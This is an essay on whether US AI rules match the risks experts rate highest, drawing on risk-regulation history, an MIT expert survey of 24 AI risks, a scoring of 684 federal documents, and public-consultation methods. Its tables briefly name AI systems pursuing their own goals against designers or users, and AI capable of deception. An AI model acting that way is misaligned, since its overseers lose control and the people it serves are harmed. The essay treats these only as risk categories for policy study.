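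Stephen Breyer, then a federal judge and later a Supreme Court justice, argued in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) that American agencies spent heavily to remove the last traces of small risks while leaving larger ones untouched. He blamed public fear, Congress's response to it and uncertain science, which he said reinforced one another.

Critics of regulation often supported this view with a table that John Morrall, an economist at the White House budget office, compiled in the 1980s. It listed federal regulations by cost per life saved, from $100,000 to $72 billion. If those figures were right, moving money from the worst rules to the best would have saved many more lives at no extra cost.

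Heinzerling, in *Regulatory costs of mythic proportions* (1998), challenged the table on two main grounds. First, it included rules that agencies had never put into effect. Dropping a rule because it would cost too much is evidence of sensible priorities. Second, Morrall had *discounted* future lives, counting a death prevented later as less than a death prevented now. This matters most for rules meant to prevent cancer, which often appears decades after exposure.

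The table shows how the discount rate changes the cost per life saved for a hypothetical rule that costs $50 million today and prevents ten deaths.

| When the ten deaths would have occurred | No discounting | 3% a year | 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| In 30 years | $5 million | $12 million | $87 million |
| In 50 years | $5 million | $22 million | $587 million |

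The same rule, saving the same ten people, can look like a very good or a very bad use of money depending on how future lives are discounted. The usual argument for discounting is that money not spent on the rule could be invested and used to save more people later. Donohue, in *Why we should discount the views of those who discount discounting*, defended discounting against Heinzerling and warned that tens of thousands of lives depend on how wisely society allocates such spending. Viscusi (2007) calculates that an effect 100 years away would have a weight of 0.05, apparently at a rate of 3%, and regards this as the normal result of treating all effects consistently.

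Heinzerling's objections weaken the most extreme figures, but they don't justify the EPA's priorities, because the agency's staff had compared the sizes of risks, not the cost of each life saved. Discounting is also a problem for people who want regulators to follow expert rankings. It makes cancer rules look wasteful, but it would also shrink the benefits of preventing climate change, which both of the EPA's expert groups ranked high. *Reducing Risk* rejected discounting for natural resources for this reason.

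Defenders of lay judgment make the more basic objection that counting deaths leaves out things that matter. Compare a sport that kills 100 willing participants a year with a factory that has a 1-in-100 chance each year of killing all 10,000 people in the town next to it. Expected deaths are equal, but the townspeople never agreed to the danger, they may get none of the profit, and the accident would destroy their community. Someone could want the factory regulated first without having miscalculated. The National Academies take a similar position in a guide to disputes about risk, calling the distinction between "actual" and "perceived" risks misconceived. The EPA's advisers accepted part of the argument, writing that public perceptions contain values such as justice and equity, and that science alone should not determine policy.

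This defense covers some public judgments better than others. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) reports an experiment in which people said how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When the researchers described the cancer vividly, people offered about the same amount even when the risk was ten times higher. Fairness and consent can justify paying more to remove an imposed risk than a chosen one, but they can't explain why a tenfold increase in the same risk should make so little difference.

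People can also fear a hazard too little. In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) argues that people who pay little attention to probability worry too much about some dangers and ignore others. EPA staff ranked radon, a natural radioactive gas that collects in houses, among the high health risks, but the agency was doing little about it. Concern for justice may be a reason to help people who live near a waste dump, but it is not a reason to neglect people who breathe radon at home.

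### Hazards with no deaths to count

In most of these cases, somebody could eventually check whether the alarm was justified. The EPA analyzed 6,000 samples of soil, air and water from Love Canal and other areas. But even when a hazard can be tested, estimates of its risk can differ widely. In 1989, an environmental group warned that Alar, a chemical used on apples, would give cancer to one in 4,200 exposed preschool children. According to Kuran and Sunstein, the EPA's later estimate was one in 250,000, and a United Nations panel thought even that was too high. Other scientists still defended the original warning.

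No AI catastrophe has happened, so there are no past cases from which to estimate the risk. Nuclear power is the closest comparison among Slovic's 30 hazards, because experts were also forecasting a disaster that had not happened. They had engineering calculations for reactors, but AI developers can't calculate failure rates the same way. So when experts and the public disagree about extreme AI risks, nobody can settle the matter by calling one side's number the actual risk. Researchers can still compare AI rules with experts' rankings.

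Slovic's findings predict that people will rate an AI catastrophe as very risky because it would be new, involuntary and deadly to many people at once. Quinnipiac's finding that 73% were concerned about human survival fits that prediction. But concern has not made extinction a priority for most voters, and Love Canal suggests that it may take an incident to do so. Before 1978, hazardous waste was a problem for specialists. Then residents, a leaking canal and a company to blame made it a national cause, and Congress acted within about two years. We should expect rules on severe AI risks to move slowly until an incident gives people a concrete example, and then perhaps very quickly.

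Rules written in response to alarm may address the wrong danger. After TWA Flight 800 crashed in 1996, killing 230 people, many Americans suspected terrorism. A White House commission proposed new security measures within 45 days, and President Clinton soon signed most of them into law, at an estimated cost to taxpayers of $400 million a year. Kuran and Sunstein note that none of the evidence pointed to a bomb or a missile. A frightening AI incident could likewise lead to strict rules for the kind of system involved, even if a different kind posed a larger risk.

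Governments have sometimes acted without waiting for a disaster. In 1987, countries agreed in Montreal to limit the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly on the basis of projected harm. Thomas credited the treaty to the broad agreement scientists from several countries had already reached. No comparable agreement exists on how likely an AI catastrophe is.

The EPA's advisers gave a reason to act even without such agreement. They argued that some risks are so serious, and recovery from them so slow, that reducing them early is like paying an insurance premium. The argument applies easily to AI, but it doesn't establish how large the premium should be. Residents of Love Canal could have made the same argument in 1978, as sincerely as people who worry about AI make it today.

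## Do AI rules match the risks that experts rate highest?

When the EPA's staff ranked environmental problems in 1987, they found that the agency's priorities resembled public opinion more than their own estimates of risk. Researchers linked to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have made a similar comparison for AI. One team asked experts how much harm each of 24 AI risks could do. A second team, with some of the same members, measured how often US federal documents deal with each risk.

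### How 272 experts rated 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a *Delphi study*, which surveys experts anonymously over several rounds and shows them the group's answers between rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for one famous person to sway the others, and the feedback lets people correct a misunderstanding or change their minds.

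The three rounds took place between September and November 2025. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 finished all three rounds. Among those who described their employer, 45% worked at universities, 5% in government and 4% at frontier AI companies.

The 24 risks came from an earlier MIT review that sorted 1,725 risks from 74 published lists. They range from discrimination and loss of privacy to AI-designed weapons. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by late 2030. They did this for two scenarios. In *business as usual*, organizations and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks. In *pragmatic mitigations*, organizations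 and governments make sensible, cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

The researchers turned each set of points into an average severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), weighting each level by the points it received, according to *Severity × Likelihood*, an interactive chart by MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study. If an expert gave 10 points to negligible harm, 20 to minor, 40 to substantial, 20 to severe and 10 to catastrophic, the score would be (10 + 40 + 120 + 80 + 50) ÷ 100 = 3.

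The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity and two others with a high chance of catastrophe. The figures for environmental harm (17%) and false information (7%) come from the trade publication PPC Land's report on the study.

| Risk | What it covers | Average severity, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
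|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | AI with skills that could cause mass harm, such as deception, hacking or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | People using AI to build weapons or attack computer systems | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | A few groups gaining power and wealth through AI | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | Systems acting against the aims of their designers or users | 3.44 or less | 17% | 9% |
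| Environmental harm | Energy use, materials and carbon emissions | 3.44 or less | 17% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | A race that leads companies or states to release unsafe systems | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | AI giving people wrong or misleading information by accident | 3.44 | 12.8% | 7% |

Environmental harm has a higher chance of catastrophe than false information but a lower average severity, because the average also counts milder levels of harm. The order of the top few risks is uncertain because the margins of error are wide. The 95% confidence interval is 17% to 26% for dangerous capabilities and 12% to 25% for power centralization.

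The experts also rated AI users and the public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks, and held governments and the developers of general-purpose AI mainly responsible for dealing with them. Controls on those developers would therefore often fall under Wilson's entrepreneurial politics, in which a few companies bear the costs and a large, unorganized public benefits.

### What the experts meant by catastrophe

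Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. An outcome counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than 1 million people, cost at least $100 billion, or caused the collapse of democracy worldwide.

A loss of $100 billion is about $12 for each person alive, which is far less severe than a million deaths. Some experts may have been thinking mainly of money, so the 21% chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks can't be read as a 21% chance of a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent and that experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot test because some risks already cause more damage than that every year.

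The 18 figures also can't be added up. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. If all 18 figures described the same event, the chance would be only 10%. The categories overlap, since an AI system that helps someone design a virus fits under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. In MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), a press release about the study, the researchers warn against combining the figures. Neil Thompson, who directs MIT FutureTech, also points out there that the nuclear and aviation industries would consider a 10% risk intolerable.

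### How researchers scored 684 federal documents

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examines how much attention the federal government gives to each of the same 24 risks. It covers 684 federal laws, bills, executive orders and agency documents whose last major activity, such as a proposal or enactment, fell between January 2020 and January 20, 2026. The documents come from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies run by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

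The MIT AI Risk Initiative, the project that both studies belong to, had already used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to score the whole archive. For each risk, a document got one of three scores:

- 1 if it did not mention the risk;
- 2 if it mentioned the risk in no more than a few sentences, without specific measures;
- 3 if it described comprehensive measures with clear procedures, usually in a paragraph or more.

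*Breadth* is the share of all documents that mention a risk (a score of 2 or 3). *Depth* is the share of those documents that cover it in detail (a score of 3). For example, 123 of the 684 documents mention dangerous capabilities, a breadth of 18%, and 40 of those 123 cover them in detail, a depth of 33%.

The last column of the table below gives the experts' estimated chance of catastrophe with pragmatic mitigations. Only five risks stayed above 10% in that scenario, and none fell below 5%.

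| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of those that treat it in detail | Experts' chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system security | 332 | 22% | 5–10% |
| Governance failure | 267 | 40% | 5–10% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 27% | 5–10% |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 16% | 7% |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 26% | 5–10% |
| Lack of transparency | 163 | 44% | 5–10% |
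| Weapons and cyberattacks | 112 or 160 | 43% or 39% | 12% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 33% | 12% |
| False information | 91 | 27% | 7% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 26% | 9% |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 5% | 12% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 36 | 19% | 11% |
| Power centralization | 21 | 5% | 11% |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 0% | 5–10% |
| Risks from many AI systems interacting | 9 | 11% | 5–10% |

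Weapons and cyberattacks have either 160 or 112 mentions, and fraud and scams have the other figure. It isn't clear which is which because the paper's appendix prints each risk's definition under the other's heading, apparently by mistake.

Federal attention only partly matches the experts' ratings. Dangerous capabilities, which experts rated highest, rank ninth of 24 by number of mentions and tenth by number of detailed documents. Weapons and cyberattacks rank about the same or slightly higher. But the other three risks that stayed above 10% even with mitigations (environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralization) are all near the bottom. Together they have ten detailed documents, compared with 73 for system security alone.

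Even the risks that documents mention often get little detail. Nearly half of all documents mention system security, but more than three-quarters of those do so only briefly. For every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mention it cover it in detail.

Competitive dynamics look well covered, with 251 mentions, but some of these may not be about reducing the risk, which is that a race will push companies or states to release unsafe systems. Much American policy aims to win that race. The model was supposed to count a document only if it addressed the risk itself, but warnings about a race are hard to distinguish from calls to win it, and only 16% of the mentions are detailed.

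### Working the formula for fraud in finance

Hung and colleagues also asked whether the documents on each risk mention the industries that the experts thought most exposed to it. In the Delphi study, the experts had rated the vulnerability of 14 sectors to each risk from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). For each combination of a sector and a risk, the *attention divergence* is

(vulnerability − 1) ÷ 4 − sector share.

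The first part converts the experts' median rating into a number between 0 and 1. The sector share is the proportion of documents mentioning the risk that also mention the sector. Experts rated finance and insurance 5 for vulnerability to fraud, which becomes (5 − 1) ÷ 4 = 1. Finance appears in 20% of the documents about fraud, so the divergence is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. By comparison, a sector with a rating of 3 that appeared in half of the documents would have a divergence of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. (If the paper did swap its labels, the 20% may describe documents about weapons and cyberattacks instead.)

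The researchers scored each sector by squaring its 24 divergences, averaging the squares, and taking the square root. This gives extra weight to large gaps. Two risks with divergences of 0.8 and 0 produce a score of 0.57, while two with 0.4 each produce 0.4, although the plain average is the same. Squaring also removes minus signs, so a sector that gets more attention than its rating suggests scores the same as one that gets less by the same amount.

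Finance had the highest score of the 14 sectors. The experts rated it extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks, but finance appears in under 30% of the documents in each of the seven broad risk groups. Public administration (government bodies outside national security) appears in more than half of the documents in every group, though its median rating exceeded 4 for only three risks.

A second version of the formula takes depth into account. It replaces the sector share with

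√(sector share × adjusted depth), where adjusted depth = 0.1 + 0.9 × depth.

The 0.1 ensures that even brief mentions count. Suppose 40% of the documents that mention both fraud and finance were detailed. The adjusted depth would be 0.46, coverage would be √(0.2 × 0.46), or about 0.30, and the divergence would be 0.70. If none were detailed, the divergence would be 0.86. On this measure, finance and health care have the largest divergences.

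A divergence of zero for fraud in finance would require every document about AI fraud to mention finance, even those about faked voices in election campaigns. Hung and colleagues say that most divergence scores are positive for this reason, and that people should use them only to compare sectors.

The formula also doesn't account for how many documents mention a risk. If only one of the 684 documents mentioned a risk, and it also mentioned finance, the sector share would be 100% and the divergence for finance would be zero or lower. The scores can suggest that documents about a risk overlook an exposed industry, but the number of documents mentioning each risk is a better guide to which risks the government is neglecting.

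### Does loudness explain what the documents cover?

If federal officials and legislators had simply followed the loudest opinion, jobs and the environment should be near the top of the table. About eight in ten Americans want the government to protect workers from AI, and people seem to feel most strongly about data centers. Yet only 36 documents mention inequality and unemployment, and 38 mention environmental harm. Artists and others concerned about copyright wrote most of the comments on the AI Action Plan, but only 16 documents mention the devaluation of human effort, which includes damage to creative work, and none covers it in detail.

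The categories don't match these complaints exactly. The environmental category covers energy use and carbon emissions, so it may not include a neighbor's complaint about noise or electricity bills. Copyright is only loosely related to the devaluation of creative work.

A bigger limitation is that the collection ends on January 20, 2026, before most of that year's rise in public attention. The people who wrote these documents were under much less public pressure than their successors, so the counts can't show how the federal government responds when that pressure is intense. They do show that federal attention was already uneven before the pressure grew.

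The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests that coverage may depend on how well a risk fits established regulatory concepts and whether legal or technical tools for it already exist. Officials have dealt with computer security and privacy for decades. An agency can ask for a security test of an AI system much as it would for other software, but there is no standard test for whether AI is concentrating too much power.

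Institutional interests probably matter too. National security appears in 415 of the documents, more than any other sector, and 282 of these discuss it in detail. Public administration appears in 392, and 269 of these discuss it in detail. Like state legislators, federal officials have written a great deal about their own use of AI, which they can control without fighting industry.

The documents show traces of the attention to visible harms found in state laws. Toxic content, which includes child sexual abuse material and hate speech, has only 38 mentions, but 45% of them are detailed, the highest share for any risk. Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, appears in 82 documents, more than twice as many as AI pursuing its own goals. The experts ranked overreliance only 20th of the 24 risks by severity, but it came eighth when they chose the three risks that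 concerned them most, so some experts share legislators' concern about it.

Companies might also have kept unwelcome subjects out of the documents. The largest AI developers have more to lose from regulation of power centralization than of any other risk, and it has 21 mentions. But Hung and colleagues offer another explanation, that distributive questions like this one divide people and seldom lead to agreement. The counts fit both explanations.

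### Which gaps are real?

AGORA leaves out most laws that apply to AI without being about it. Fraud is a crime whether or not the criminal used a cloned voice, and banks and hospitals are already heavily regulated. Some of finance's large divergence may therefore be harmless. The same may be true of several neglected risks, since competition law can restrain a dominant company and environmental law applies to a data center's generators.

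No older body of law was written for AI pursuing its own goals. Only ten of the 684 documents discuss this risk in detail, and only one covers in detail the risks from many AI systems interacting. Some documents about dangerous capabilities may help address the first risk, because that category includes harm from systems acting against human goals. But these two gaps are harder to dismiss than the ones in finance or the environment.

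The totals overstate how much regulation exists. The collection mixes enacted laws with proposals, and a bill that dies in committee counts as much as a major executive order. It also lists sections of some larger bills separately. For example, one entry is a section of a flood-forecasting law, and that section discusses AI as a possible research priority. So a risk with 100 mentions may have very few binding rules.

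The scoring is another source of error. According to CSET, the researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 after comparing five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the models tended to mark a risk as covered wherever a document used governance language. That could especially inflate the count for governance failure, which is second in the table. The project published its map before finishing a systematic check of the scores. Large differences, such as 332 mentions against 21, should hold up despite some misclassification, but the difference between 36 and 38 is not meaningful.

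### Are the experts an intense minority too?

Using expert ratings as the yardstick assumes that experts are less subject to distortion than the public. But the experts surveyed were also partly self-selected. The researchers approached 826 people directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. Other respondents came through professional networks or a public form on which people could nominate themselves. Saeri and colleagues concede that those who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. That would resemble the pattern in campaign groups, whose members hold stronger views than other people who share their concern.

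The design may have made this worse, since the experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. Only 34 people claimed expertise in environmental harm, compared with 163 in lack of transparency. People usually spend years studying a danger only if they think it is serious. In effect, each risk was rated by its own issue public, which makes it hard to compare the ratings across risks.

The question about top concerns avoids this problem because every expert could choose from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 27%, followed by power centralization (24%), disinformation (22%), and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared reality (just under 22% each). Environmental harm was not among the top five, even though the specialists had given it a 17% chance of catastrophe. So the two most obvious expert priorities remain when specialists don't rate their own subjects,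 but the case that federal officials neglect the environment is weaker.

The experts' probabilities may also be too high. Forecasting research has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes a much higher chance than *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions. In earlier forecasting tournaments, estimates for an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. However, one of those tournaments defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths, so we should expect a large gap between its estimates and the experts' figures. Saeri and colleagues say their results are within an order of magnitude of estimates from forecasting platforms, but the true figure could still be 2% where the experts gave 20%.

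It is also unclear how much of the risk the experts were attributing to AI. In a comment on a forum post by one of the researchers, Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered all causes, not just AI. If they would change little, AI may have become associated with dangers that already existed. For instance, an expert might count a $100 billion cyberattack as an AI catastrophe because the attackers had used a chatbot for part of the work, even though an attack could cost that much without AI. The data can't answer Grilo's question because the experts weren't asked for the chance of each catastrophe in a world without AI.

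Some experts had doubts about the questions. PPC Land quotes one who called the question about inequality and unemployment severely flawed because it counted losses without subtracting gains. If 200 graphic designers who each earn $50,000 lose a year's work, their $10 million loss is enough to count as "substantial" harm on the study's scale, even if everyone else is better off.

These criticisms apply most strongly to the size of the probabilities. A panel that exaggerated every risk by the same factor would still rank the risks correctly. Its ranking would be wrong only if some groups of specialists exaggerated more than others. That is plausible, but nobody has measured it.

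Even a correct ranking would not tell regulators where to begin, because the study didn't ask which safeguards work or what they cost. Judging roughly by the difference between the two scenarios, pragmatic mitigations would cut the chance of catastrophe by about 10 percentage points for dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, 9 for weapons and cyberattacks, 8 for AI pursuing its own goals, 7 for power centralization and 5 for environmental harm. If those differences are right, some of the risks that federal documents cover least are ones that ordinary regulation would reduce least, which is easier to defend than neglecting the risks it could reduce most. That defense doesn't apply to AI pursuing its own goals, because the experts expected mitigations to cut that risk almost in half.

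This is weak evidence, though. Risks with higher initial ratings have more room to drop, and the researchers described the mitigations so briefly that two experts could have imagined quite different policies.

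## What would bring AI rules closer to the largest risks?

No single reform can meet all three yardsticks for judging distortion. Officials can learn what the majority wants by polling a random sample of citizens, and can weigh people's stakes by also measuring how much they care. Neither method will identify a severe risk that most people underrate, so officials also need expert rankings and incident reports. Reformers also disagree about whether the public should pay more attention to AI or less.

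### Hearing from people who do not volunteer

Random-sample surveys are the cheapest way to reach people who would never write to an agency. They can show whether rules match majority opinion, as long as the questions resemble the choices officials face. In Voice of the People's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026), nearly all the questions came from bills in Congress or proposals by the executive branch. The organization surveyed more than 40,000 Americans on 14 topics, including AI, and found 106 policies on which majorities of both parties agreed nationally.

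Such samples are sometimes less random than they look. The Program for Public Consultation's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 2,509 people nationwide and 2,000 in Iowa, but drew them from online panels whose members had signed up to answer surveys. Pollsters can adjust a sample to match the population's age, sex and education, but they can't easily adjust for whatever makes some people join a panel.

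Surveys also record opinions that people may have formed a few seconds earlier. A *deliberative poll* is meant to measure what people would think if they had time to learn about an issue. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), the political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s. Organizers poll a random sample, give the participants balanced briefing materials, and bring them together to talk in small groups and question experts who disagree. Then they repeat the poll. Many organizers also poll a control group that doesn't deliberate, to see how much opinion would have changed anyway.

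Fishkin's group at Stanford, the Deliberative Democracy Lab, has run several of these polls on AI. Its *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes one from October 2025 about Colorado's law on automated decisions in areas such as hiring, health care and housing. The poll had 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with 340 people in control groups. It did not bind Colorado's legislators, who cut the law back the following year.

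A month later, the group polled 503 people in the United States and India about AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favored agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones. They were more open to those uses if the agent had to protect privacy or get the user's approval before completing an action. Six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, were partners in the project. Outside groups checked the briefing materials for balance, but the poll was about how to develop and use agents, so the results can't show whether participants thought some other AI risk mattered more.

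Deliberation about AI may not build support for stricter laws. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology*, a research center's page of summaries, describes a controlled experiment in which people who learned about specific uses of AI in decision-making became more supportive of those uses. If the participants had been worrying about the wrong things, this change would bring their opinions more in line with the expected harm.

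### A citizens' assembly in Washington State

Members of a *citizens' assembly* write recommendations together instead of only answering a second poll. In spring 2026, Snohomish County, north of Seattle, held one on how the county government should use AI. The organizers mailed invitations to thousands of residents and chose members from those who replied so that the group resembled the county's population. They paid each member $500 and provided childcare, according to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026).

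The assembly met over three weekends. Members heard from academics and company leaders, studied a list of AI tools the county already used, and acted out scenes such as a 911 call that an AI system fails to understand. On the last day they voted anonymously on their phones, and a recommendation needed 80% support to pass.

The members passed 35 recommendations, including that county staff disclose when they use AI to answer a resident's email, that humans always make the final decisions, and that a new oversight board sort the county's AI systems by risk and decide how to audit them. A proposal that the county should not use AI to replace a whole department or class of jobs failed with 79% of the vote. KNKX reports that there were 29 members, so if everyone voted, the proposal got 23 votes, one short of passing. The high threshold stopped a bare majority from imposing its views, but it also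 let any six members block a proposal.

The assembly had two weaknesses that a larger one could share. First, self-selection returns when people decide whether to accept the invitation. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which organizers invite 10,000 to 30,000 random people and hold a lottery among those who opt in. Suppose they invite 10,000 people, 10% of whom feel strongly about AI. If 10% of that group and 2% of everyone else accept, the pool contains 100 people with strong feelings and 180 others. A lottery for 40 places would pick about 14 people with strong feelings, while a representative group would have four.

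Balancing the group by age or income would not correct this, because people with strong feelings may be of any age or income. Organizers could ask everyone who accepts the invitation how they feel about AI and also balance the group on their answers. Many members in Snohomish arrived with strong views, for and against. People can also leave partway through. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* lists 40 members at the start, so 11 may have dropped out.

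The other weakness is that organizers choose the subject. Some members wanted to discuss the environmental effects of data centers, but facilitators kept returning to matters the county directly controls. The dissatisfied members wrote their own environmental recommendations, and the organizers agreed to print them as an appendix. Meanwhile, the county council approved an emergency halt to data center development for at least six months, as Richmond (2026) reported that June in *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium*. The assembly's work received formal recognition in July, and council members said they would consider making its recommendations law.

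The comparison is a little unfair, because the council voted on data centers before it received the assembly's report. But it shows that an assembly with only advisory power can study one AI issue while officials act on another.

Assemblies elsewhere have reached similar conclusions. In French-speaking Switzerland, 40 randomly selected residents produced 20 proposals centered on privacy, transparency and human control, according to EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*. In Britain, University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* supports a permanent national assembly on AI and society, which could consider more than one use of AI at a time. For assemblies to help rules reflect expected harm as well as majority opinion, organizers would have to ask members to rank risks after hearing experts debate them. None of these trials did this, so we don't know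 whether ordinary citizens would then give more weight to rare catastrophes.

### Letting people show how much they care

Quadratic voting suits the standard that gives more weight to people with more at stake. Each person gets a fixed budget of credits, and *n* votes on one proposal cost *n*² credits. The first vote costs 1 credit and the tenth costs 19, so people buy many votes only on what matters most to them.

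The square makes the number of votes proportional to a person's stake. Suppose someone with a stake of *s* values each vote at 2*s* credits. Buying *n* votes leaves them better off by

2*sn* − *n*² = *s*² − (*n* − *s*)²,

which is largest when *n* = *s*. A person who cares twice as much therefore buys twice as many votes.

Suppose 100 people vote on an AI rule. The 60 supporters have a stake of 1 each, and the 40 opponents have a stake of 1.2 each. (The example allows fractions of a vote.)

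| | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60 | 40 |
| Votes each | 1 | 1.2 |
| Credits each | 1 | 1.44 |
| Total votes | 60 | 48 |

The rule passes, which is the right outcome by the stake-weighted standard because its supporters have more at stake in total. Opponents would win only if each had a stake of more than 1.5.

An election could favor the opponents of an AI rule even if most voters support it. If the 40 opponents in a group of 100 voters have an organization, perhaps half of them will choose a candidate on this issue alone, compared with a fifth of the 60 supporters. A candidate then gains 20 votes by opposing the rule and 12 by backing it. Quadratic voting removes the advantage opponents get from being organized but keeps the influence they get from caring more.

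Organization could still matter. If a campaign group persuaded all 40 opponents to buy 1.6 votes each, they would have 64 votes and win. This would cost each opponent 2.56 credits, more than their own stake justifies, but campaign groups are good at persuading members to do more than they would alone. Fake accounts would be an even bigger problem, since ten votes cost 100 credits from one account but only 10 credits when spread across ten accounts.

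A fixed budget also favors people with only one concern. *Quadratic Voting*, an explanation by the advocacy group RadicalxChange, describes the budget as a limited amount of voice that everyone has to divide among issues. With 100 credits, someone who cares about a single issue can buy ten votes on it. Someone who cares just as much about that issue, and equally about three others, can buy only five votes on each.

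In 2018, Cavaillé and colleagues compared the method with ordinary ratings among 3,551 Americans on ten policies, none of which concerned AI. In follow-up tests four months later, differences in votes bought with credits predicted differences in behavior at least twice as large as differences in ordinary ratings did. Adding a question about personal importance to the ratings increased the predicted differences by at most half. The follow-up samples were too small to show reliably that credits predicted behavior better than ratings with the importance question. Credits also put some people off, since 6% of those who had to use them dropped out, compared with 1% of the others.

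Giving people a limited budget of credits to spend across issues would probably be most useful where nearly everyone gives the same answer. Most Americans want the government to prioritize both protecting workers from AI and keeping AI under human control, and a credit budget would show which they would give up first. It would not fill gaps in their knowledge, and voters who think extinction likely but rank other issues higher would probably spend their credits on those issues.

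### Better questions and better readers

Agencies already listen mainly to specific points, so they could ask for them. An agency that wants to regulate AI in hospitals might ask how often doctors override the software's advice, and what happens when they don't. Nurses could answer that without a lawyer, whereas a broad question like "What should our AI policy be?" invites slogans. Answers to targeted questions help officials estimate risks, which they need to do to regulate by expected harm. But officials may then hear only about risks they already had in mind, so they should also ask what they have missed.

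Some people, such as job applicants whom a program has unfairly rejected, are unlikely to see questions posted on a government website. An agency could contact a random sample of applicants, or ask legal aid offices and unions to find affected people. *Lost in Translation* recommends that policymakers rethink when and how they consult, and suggests that free chatbots could help the public understand technical documents.

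At least seven federal agencies report using AI to help analyze public comments, according to Spangher and colleagues. The researchers built DOCKETBench to test how well language models represent what the public says. They gave five models 558 proposed rules, asked how each rule should change, and compared the answers with real comments. Between 18% and 30% of the models' claims matched a claim by a human commenter. The models were much better at imitating form, and 65% to 82% of their arguments and writing styles resembled those of real commenters.

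The researchers also checked which commenters the models agreed with. They counted how often a model and a commenter agreed on points both had addressed.

| Model | Agreed most with | Agreed least with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Government bodies (68%) | Labor unions (38%) |
| GPT-5 mini | Government bodies (65%) | Labor unions (48%) |
| GPT-5 | Industry (68%) | Labor unions (61%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Government bodies (47%) | Labor unions (26%) |
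| Llama 3.1 8B | Government bodies (68%) | Expert organizations (40%) |

Three-quarters of the unions' claims were about safety, compared with 6% of the models'. About 60% of GPT-5 mini's claims were about procedure, compared with 16% of human claims, and it opposed proposals outright much less often than people did. Telling a model to write as a union member changed its stance and made it write more, but hardly changed the share of its claims that real commenters had also made. For GPT-5, that share rose from 18% to 25% when Spangher and colleagues gave it facts taken from comments on other rules. They conclude that the models lack information about what groups want, rather than instructions to represent them.

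The test had models write comments rather than summarize them, and a model with the comments in front of it might do better. All five models are also well behind the best ones available in late 2026. But a summary that still shifted the focus toward legal procedure would add to the advantage lawyers already have. Staff could check by reading a random sample of comments from each type of commenter and seeing whether the summary includes their main points.

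Models can also make useful claims that no human has made. Between 8% and 17% of the models' comments were on topics that no human commenter had focused on. If some of those topics were real dangers that no group was lobbying about, the models would help with the expected-harm yardstick. However, DOCKETBench doesn't measure whether the claims were correct.

Researchers have also tried using models in place of citizens. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, a 2026 paper, simulated a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll about whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Even when given the records of real survey respondents, the models did not reproduce the participants' starting opinions or how those opinions changed.

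Real people can instead tell an AI agent what they want and have it argue for them, which would let them take part in far more decisions. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), 746 people helped divide an AI safety budget using three methods: joining the discussion themselves, sending an agent, and telling a single AI system their views. Most people liked joining in best. Sending an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI system and joining in themselves, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness.

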